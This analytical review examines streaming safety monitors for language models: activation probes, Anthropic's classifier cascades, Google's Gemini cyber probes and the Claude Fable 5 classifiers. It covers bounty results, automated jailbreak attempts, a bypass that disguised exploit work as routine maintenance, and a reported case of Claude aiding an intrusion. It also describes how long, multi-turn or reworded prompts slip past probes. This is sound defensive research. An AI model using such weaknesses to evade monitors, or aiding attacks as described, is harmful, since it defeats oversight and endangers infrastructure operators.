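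Kelp and PGuard, both from the same group at Alibaba, read the main model's internal activations, much as probes do, and add a small scoring module instead of running a second language model. Kelp increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, adding about 0.4 milliseconds per token. On a test of harmful prompts, it cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5 to 2.0 per cent.

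*PGuard* reports an overhead of 0.8 to 2.3 per cent on a model with 122 billion parameters. Its developers estimate that running a large separate monitor can raise the total cost of serving a model to as much as 2.7 times the original. Their module can update its record of the text at every token but score only every tenth, so at most nine more tokens are generated before the next check. Of the harmful responses it detected, it flagged 86 per cent within the first tenth of their length. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can install such a module, whereas an operator can use a separate monitor like the SCM on a model reached only through another company's service.

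Other designs differ in how much text a monitor sees before it decides. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it. It learns only from labels for whole responses, which it gradually refines into labels for tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) judges complete sentences while the model keeps writing, and a buffer releases only those that pass. *SentGuard* argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, so token-level monitors raise frequent false alarms. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) has its monitor forecast where an unfinished answer is heading. That might catch harm sooner, but it also means stopping an answer for something the model has not yet written.

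*NExT-Guard* (2026) needs neither token labels nor classifier training. In PGuard's comparison, it wrongly flagged 44 per cent of harmless replies to requests that only sounded dangerous. The PGuard researchers had to choose its threshold themselves, so it may perform better than this result suggests.

There is little evidence on cyberattacks. FineHarm includes some hacking, such as a request for steps to break into someone's email, and Qwen3Guard's policy puts hacking in a broad category of non-violent crime, but neither project reports separate results for it. PGuard's developers tested cybersecurity, but only on users' requests, not on answers in progress. Their best version reached an F1 of 0.95 on requests for help with known attack techniques, compared with 0.77 for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. On a set of questions about hazardous cyber knowledge, the best PGuard score was 0.58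 and Qwen3Guard's was 0.07. Those questions resemble exam questions, which may be why monitors trained on overtly harmful text miss them.

None of the published tests of the SCM, Kelp, Qwen3Guard and PGuard cover operational technology. An instruction to change a pump's speed can be safe or dangerous depending on the pump, but it contains no word that a general safety dataset would mark as harmful.

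## Two-stage monitors that read a model's internal activations

Kelp and PGuard avoid most of the computation a second language model would need by reading the main model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, in which an activation probe scores every exchange with almost no extra computation and a separate language model checks only the exchanges that score high. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not infrastructure or hacking. The design can be carried over to other subjects, and Anthropic has since built classifiers for cyber misuse, but the error rates from these tests cannot be carried over. For cyberattacks, the closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's tests of probes on its Gemini models.

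### The first generation

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that describe permitted and prohibited content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category in such a list. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Then they trained two classifiers on the results, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. When the rules change, a developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for real cases of misuse.

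The output classifier worked token by token, like the Streaming Content Monitor, but it needed no labels for individual words. The researchers trained it to predict at each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. During training, they gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since one score above the threshold ends the answer even if later scores would be low.

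Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only its trained refusals, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4 per cent and increased compute by 23.7 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

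People in a bug bounty attacked a stricter prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public test a system focused on chemical weapons. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got past all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

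One report in the bounty also looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it was caused by a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues encountered such errors too, and they list reliable infrastructure as a separate security requirement.

### Judging the exchange as a whole

Separate input and output classifiers can both miss harm that becomes visible only when the prompt and answer are read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model answers, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it, reusing its earlier calculations. Their existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, could do this without special training.

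The exchange classifier appeared to do better than the older design in red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of eight target questions answered, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got all eight questions answered, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run because a larger model had to read the outputs.

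Successful attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two of the attacks that had worked against the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and to 32.3 per cent with the other. They caution that such a large difference suggests attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

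### What a cascade costs

The researchers turned to a cascade to bring the cost down. Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, *c*₂ the cost of the second stage, and *e* the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Every exchange goes through the first stage and a share *e* also goes through the second, so the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

Both stages of Anthropic's first cascade were language models. The second stage was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first cost about a third as much and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic to the second. If the second stage's cost, *c*₂, is 1, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.1, or 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

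Total compute therefore falls by only a little more than half, even though 90 per cent of exchanges never reach the second-stage model. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from updating the second-stage model alone. By the same formula, escalating nothing would cut the cascade's remaining compute by 23 per cent, whereas a first stage that used no compute would cut it by 77 per cent.

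The saving limits accuracy, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 98 per cent of prohibited exchanges and the second flags 95 per cent of those, the cascade catches about 93 per cent. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. They can do this because an exchange that the first stage flags by mistake gets a second check instead of a refusal.

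### How the probe scores a token

A language model passes each token through many layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations. Anthropic's probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*s*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

Here *a*(*t*) is the list of activations from all layers at token *t*, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The probe is called linear because it uses only multiplication and addition. The raw score *s* can be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts it to the scale from 0 to 1, so 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −3 becomes 0.05.

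The researchers calculate that such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can still get a high score in a harmless text. During training, the probe therefore averages the raw scores over the last 16 tokens:

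*m*(*t*) = [*s*(*t*) + *s*(*t* − 1) + … + *s*(*t* − 15)] / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is −1.4 and the spike disappears. Sixteen tokens in a row at 3 still average 3. The researchers tried other lengths and found that much shorter and much longer windows both did worse. In use, they replace this average with a running one:

*r*(*t*) = *α* · *s*(*t*) + (1 − *α*) · *r*(*t* − 1)

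The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older scores lose weight. The running average is more convenient because the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Learning from one label per exchange

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Cunningham and colleagues explain the difficulty with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. Only one later turns harmful, so one is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If training counts all tokens equally, the shared opening appears once with each label, and the probe learns to score it 0.5. A monitor that scored harmless text this way would be of little use on live text.

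Instead of labelling individual words, Anthropic's researchers changed how much each token counts in the loss:

*v*(*t*) = exp(*m*(*t*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*m*(*u*)/*τ*)

*L* = Σ *v*(*t*) · *ℓ*(*t*)

The first formula, a softmax, gives each token a weight *v*(*t*) that grows steeply with its averaged score. The sum in the denominator covers all positions *u* in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. In the second formula, *ℓ*(*t*) is the ordinary penalty for a wrong score at token *t*. It is −log *p* in a harmful exchange and −log(1 − *p*) in a harmless one, where *p* is the averaged score on the scale from 0 to 1. A small *τ* concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a very large *τ* spreads it evenly across all tokens. The researchers set *τ* to 1.

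Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2. Their softmax weights are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The table shows the loss for each label.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

In the harmful exchange, the low scores at the start are correct, because the harm comes at the end. Softmax weights barely penalise these scores, whereas equal weights would penalise them heavily. In the harmless exchange, the high score at the end is a false positive, and softmax weights nearly triple its penalty, which suits a monitor that stops the whole answer after a single flag.

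The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attempts they had not used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat conversations. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which did better than the smaller of the two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse without the averaging or the softmax weights, or with activations from fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers. The researchers cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that reads whole code repositories.

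Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two language models. The probe and the language models tended to make mistakes on different exchanges. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same data they used to measure the result, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

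Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* goes further and argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can shape a model's words more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, but the test shows only that the errors differ. It used recorded attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the probe.

### The production system

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

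*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25. The classifier can therefore outweigh the probe, but only when its score is clearly negative.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live exchanges but its scores do not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent, so the second stage cleared more than 99 per cent of what it received.

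If the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives a *C* of 0.055 instead of 0.433. This is 7.9 times lower, close to the reduction of roughly 8 times that the researchers report. Anthropic puts the total additional compute at about 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic describes 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate on harmless queries and calls it an 87 per cent drop from the first generation. Both statements need correcting. The figure is the share of traffic flagged, whether harmful or not, so the share wrongly flagged can't be higher. The 87 per cent comes from a comparison with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals reported in 2025, which was statistically uncertain and came from classifiers with different rules. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with current rules, it refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, which makes the drop to 0.05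 per cent about a third.

### How much the red-teaming proves

The researchers compare four systems. They give no margins of error for the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities, but the counts are enough to calculate them. The intervals below are exact 95 per cent Poisson intervals, the standard choice for rare, independent events.

| System | Model it protected | Compute (older design = 100) | Vulnerabilities and attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
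|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0.050% |

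The saving in compute is clearly large, but both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the production system.

Cunningham and colleagues also call the production system the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this is thin. The intervals for the four systems all overlap. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the production system, and they would have found about 3.7 on average if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system. If the two were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the production system about 15 per cent of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because attempts are not independent. One skilled person may send thousands of them and find several related weaknesses.

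The test conditions also differed, because each system protected the model current at the time, and a newer model may refuse more requests on its own. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight target questions and showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. These changes should have encouraged universal jailbreaks, but they may also have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which also count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

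Time to discovery is no better as a measure, because a system with five discoveries has five chances of a quick one. The researchers note that the quickest successful attack on the production system took 30 hours, the longest minimum of the four systems, but it was also the only successful attack on that system. The average time to discovery for the cascade of two language models was 33 hours, longer than that one attack took.

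All these counts depend on how the researchers grade answers. They have an unprotected model answer each target question, and a language model turns the typical contents of its answers into a list of points. Another model then checks how many of those points a red-teamer's answer contains. Sharma and colleagues found that long answers could earn points simply by including more material, and they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. But graders can also miss disguised answers, and in the 2025 public test the grader sometimes refused to grade.

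A system can still be vulnerable even if nobody wins a bounty for breaking it. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade of two language models answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic says that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak for the production system, which went through about 1,700 hours of testing. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

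How much effort an attack takes may be a more useful measure than whether an attack exists. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

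### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder for a probe to detect than requests about nerve agents, because most security techniques are dual use and harmful requests look somewhat like ordinary programming. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Google used the findings when it deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini.

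These probes read activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and only for the user's input, so they could not have detected Claude's own suggestion in Monterrey.

The study's main question is how to combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict on a prompt. The simplest design, the mean linear probe, gives each token a linear score and averages the scores. A second keeps a running average, as Anthropic's system does in deployment, and takes its highest value. An attention probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then learns how much weight to give each token in the average. MultiMax takes the highest token score instead of an average. The researchers selected a combination of the last two designs for further experiments. It calculates attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

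They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best possible performance. It arrived at designs similar to MultiMax without being given any information about them.

### Why long prompts defeat an average

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens and contained mostly harmless code. The mean linear probe missed 99.13 per cent of the attacks in these long prompts, and the attention probe missed 87.88 per cent.

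Averaging the token scores explains most of this. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 200 tokens that each score 5, and 899,800 harmless tokens that each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false positives more likely in long prompts, because a single misleading token can cause one. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

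Ten-token windows are a compromise, short enough for a brief attack to fill but long enough that a single stray token usually cannot fill one. The table shows error rates, in per cent, for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a classifier. The first three columns of figures show false positives and the rest show false negatives.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding requests | Harmless security questions | Long harmless prompts | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | Attacks reworded by another model |
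|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.01 | 16.78 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.07 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 |
| Selected probe, windows of ten | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
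| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 5.37 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 27.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 |

Training on long prompts solves the problem directly, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe and AlphaEvolve's design perform almost as well without training on long prompts.

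The running-average probe appears to detect attacks well, but it also flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which would make it too disruptive for people who work in the field. Anthropic's production system uses a similar rule, so it may have the same problem. The result does not establish that, because Anthropic's probe uses all layers and the softmax-weighted loss, and an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

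Kramár and colleagues rank the designs by a single weighted error, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare. But it also gives the plain attention probe a fairly low error of 3.53 per cent, even though the probe misses nearly nine out of ten long attacks. An operator who expects determined attackers would do better to look at the separate columns.

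None of the monitors works well against an adversary who adapts. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had reworded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Attacks spread over several turns were also hard to detect, perhaps partly because the training set contained only 41 such attacks.

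### Pairing a probe with a prompted model

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It passes requests with scores in between to a Gemini model prompted to act as a classifier. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never flags an exchange without the second stage.

A cascade that sent about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the formula *C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂ implies that this setting sent only about 2 per cent of requests to Flash. Sending Flash more than the best share of requests made the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. Most of the error bars overlap, so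 the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Researchers have continued to study what a probe should read. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines probes that read the activations after the system adds a short instruction to the user's message. The system then removes the instruction and lets the model answer as usual, so the check does not require a separate run of the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes to sabotage by the AI model. The probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, while using a fraction of the compute, and the paper strongly recommends them for any model with strong offensive cyber abilities.

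*Telling FIBS* also notes that a probe, however well designed, can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. In Monterrey, Claude had recognised the gateway as an important target, so its activations probably contained signs of this that a probe could detect. If a model opened a valve without knowing that the pipe behind it would burst, a probe would have much less to detect.

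## Claude Fable 5 and its cybersecurity classifiers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has a two-stage monitor that blocks most offensive security work. Claude Mythos 5 has the same parameters but runs without the cyber part of that monitor. At first, Mythos 5 was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

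Anthropic split the release because the model is unusually good at breaking into software. In April it had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to Glasswing partners and, according to its launch post, had made a general release conditional on stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its report on tests of the new models, includes a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, succeeded in 9 per cent.

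Mythos 5 did less well against industrial equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute ran early versions of it in a simulated industrial control system. They reached two of seven milestones involving operational technology and never completed the attack. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute drew no strong conclusion from the result.

### From a flag to a weaker model

Fable 5's cyber monitor follows the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, then the probe and a trained classifier together decide whether to block suspicious exchanges. In its apps, Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Developers using Anthropic's main API instead get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback model.

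Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 limits harm only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, but an automated attacker built by Anthropic still got it to complete 57 per cent of a set of short offensive tasks. Someone who sets off Fable 5's classifiers may therefore still get Opus 4.8 to do part of the work. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 already did. It bases this claim on the classifiers having fired consistently in every cyber evaluation it ran.

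To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. Automated attackers then tried to get past the classifiers over repeated rounds, and Anthropic added their attacks to the training data each time. It weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it believes such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

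This weighting suits a case like Monterrey, where Claude built attack tools over many rounds of ordinary-looking repairs. The testing company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion) from a model with very similar safeguards. The company reported that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together, not just to risky keywords.

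However, the classifiers can't flag an attack until its pieces appear. ExploitBench gives a model up to 300 turns to attack the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. That is early in an attack that needs hundreds of steps, but it could be too late to stop one that needs a dozen.

### What the classifiers should block

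After the launch, Anthropic published a policy that sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, tampering with logs, sabotage of power or water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, writing exploits, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
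| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic also monitors traffic offline, so a request that the classifiers allow may still attract attention later.

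Under this policy, Fable 5's classifiers should have stopped much of what Claude did in Monterrey. The policy prohibits deleting logs to hide an intrusion, and it classifies guessing passwords and moving from one computer to the next as high-risk. The network survey is harder to classify. The policy treats scanning public systems as low-risk and ordinary network administration as benign, but the attacker was surveying a private network from the inside. Claude might therefore still have pointed out the industrial gateway in an exchange that the classifiers allowed.

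Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but to let it find the rest. This rule looks almost impossible for a classifier to apply, because neither the request nor a half-written answer shows whether other models could find the vulnerability. In practice, the classifier has to guess from how difficult the task looks, or block all vulnerability finding.

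### Tests before the release

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Nobody tried to disguise the tasks, so the result shows that the classifiers detect open hacking, but not how well they work against someone trying to fool them.

The launch post also mentions an external bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into a version of Opus 4.8 that had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. According to the system card, the public competition on that version drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes correspond to roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for a single, fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of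 which succeeded.

Bounty participants could not use the API, which ruled out heavy automation, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could send a model up to 400 messages and rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers stopped it. It completed 5 per cent of its tasks with Fable 5, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent with Opus 4.7. This test is better evidence than the bounty, although Anthropic wrote the tasks and describes most of them as simple.

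The AI Security Institute had less time but got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using the time its testers needed to compare Fable 5 with other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

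Another tester, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The two results suggest that the classifiers stop people who copy a jailbreak from the internet but only slow down specialists who devise their own. Anthropic seems to have expected roughly this, since it predicted that the safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

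The tasks Anthropic describes in the system card involve exploits, ransomware, worms and break-ins. None involves industrial equipment, so these tests provide little evidence of whether the classifiers would detect an attack on a pump or a circuit breaker.

### The 5 per cent figure and the first complaints

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as hacking.

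Suppose that 4,500 of 100,000 sessions fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the classifiers miss nothing. If 1,000 of the 4,500 contain something the policy means to block, the other 3,500 are false positives, which is 3.5 per cent of the 99,000 permitted sessions. If only 100 contain such content, the false positive rate is 4.4 per cent. The two rates are similar, but the share of fallbacks that are mistaken rises from 78 per cent to 98 per cent. Anthropic's figure does not show which case is closer to the truth.

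It is also a poor guide to any particular group of users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one of their tests, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Anthropic would not count it as a false positive if the classifiers stopped a penetration tester with a signed contract, because its policy is to block such work for ordinary users.

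The figure also cannot be compared with the 0.05 per cent of traffic that Anthropic's earlier two-stage monitor flagged, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.25 per cent chance of being flagged, a session of 20 exchanges would have a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one flag.

Users soon found harmless questions that triggered the classifiers. The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A day later, the same question got a normal reply. But *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports hardly any encounters with the classifiers.

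The angriest complaints were about Anthropic's plan for a safeguard that would secretly make Fable 5's answers worse when someone appeared to be building a competing frontier model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it reversed the policy within about a day. Such requests now openly fall back to Opus 4.8. The episode had nothing to do with cyberattacks, but the objection applies to any monitor that intervenes in secret, because neither users nor outside testers could have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

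### The bypass report and the shutdown

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

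In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, a detail missing from the 12 June statement. The technique presented the work as ordinary software maintenance, so it did not resemble an obvious attack.

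On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says that this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure, also for that technique only. The figure does not measure the share of all jailbreaks or cyberattacks that Fable 5 stops. Anthropic's post does not give the number of attempts or explain how much the testers varied the wording. Anthropic also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but it does not attribute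 the 99 per cent figure to them.

If 1 per cent of attempts succeeded and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says the few that get through yield too little detail to help an attacker. Still, a persistent attacker faces a lower barrier than a rate of 99 per cent per attempt suggests.

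Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. These false positives are hard to avoid because the behaviour the classifier is meant to block looks like ordinary programming work.

### What counts as a bypass

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had entered the safety margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it.

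Some security specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris confirmed in an article that the supposed jailbreak was essentially a request to fix code, and argued that the export controls harmed US cyber defence (cited in Willison, 2026). *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents the shutdown as a dilemma because the same tools help defenders and attackers.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains the government's view that if someone can jailbreak a frontier model into producing offensive tools, people who threaten national security could gain the same ability. On this view, the failure of the barrier meant to keep Mythos-level hacking from the public matters more than the vulnerabilities in the report.

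Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the output in the report was harmless, since anyone could have got it elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. If researchers try a bypass only on easy vulnerabilities, they will get results that weak models can match, even if the bypass might also work on hard ones. To settle the question, someone would have to test the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but it describes only tests on the vulnerabilities in the report.

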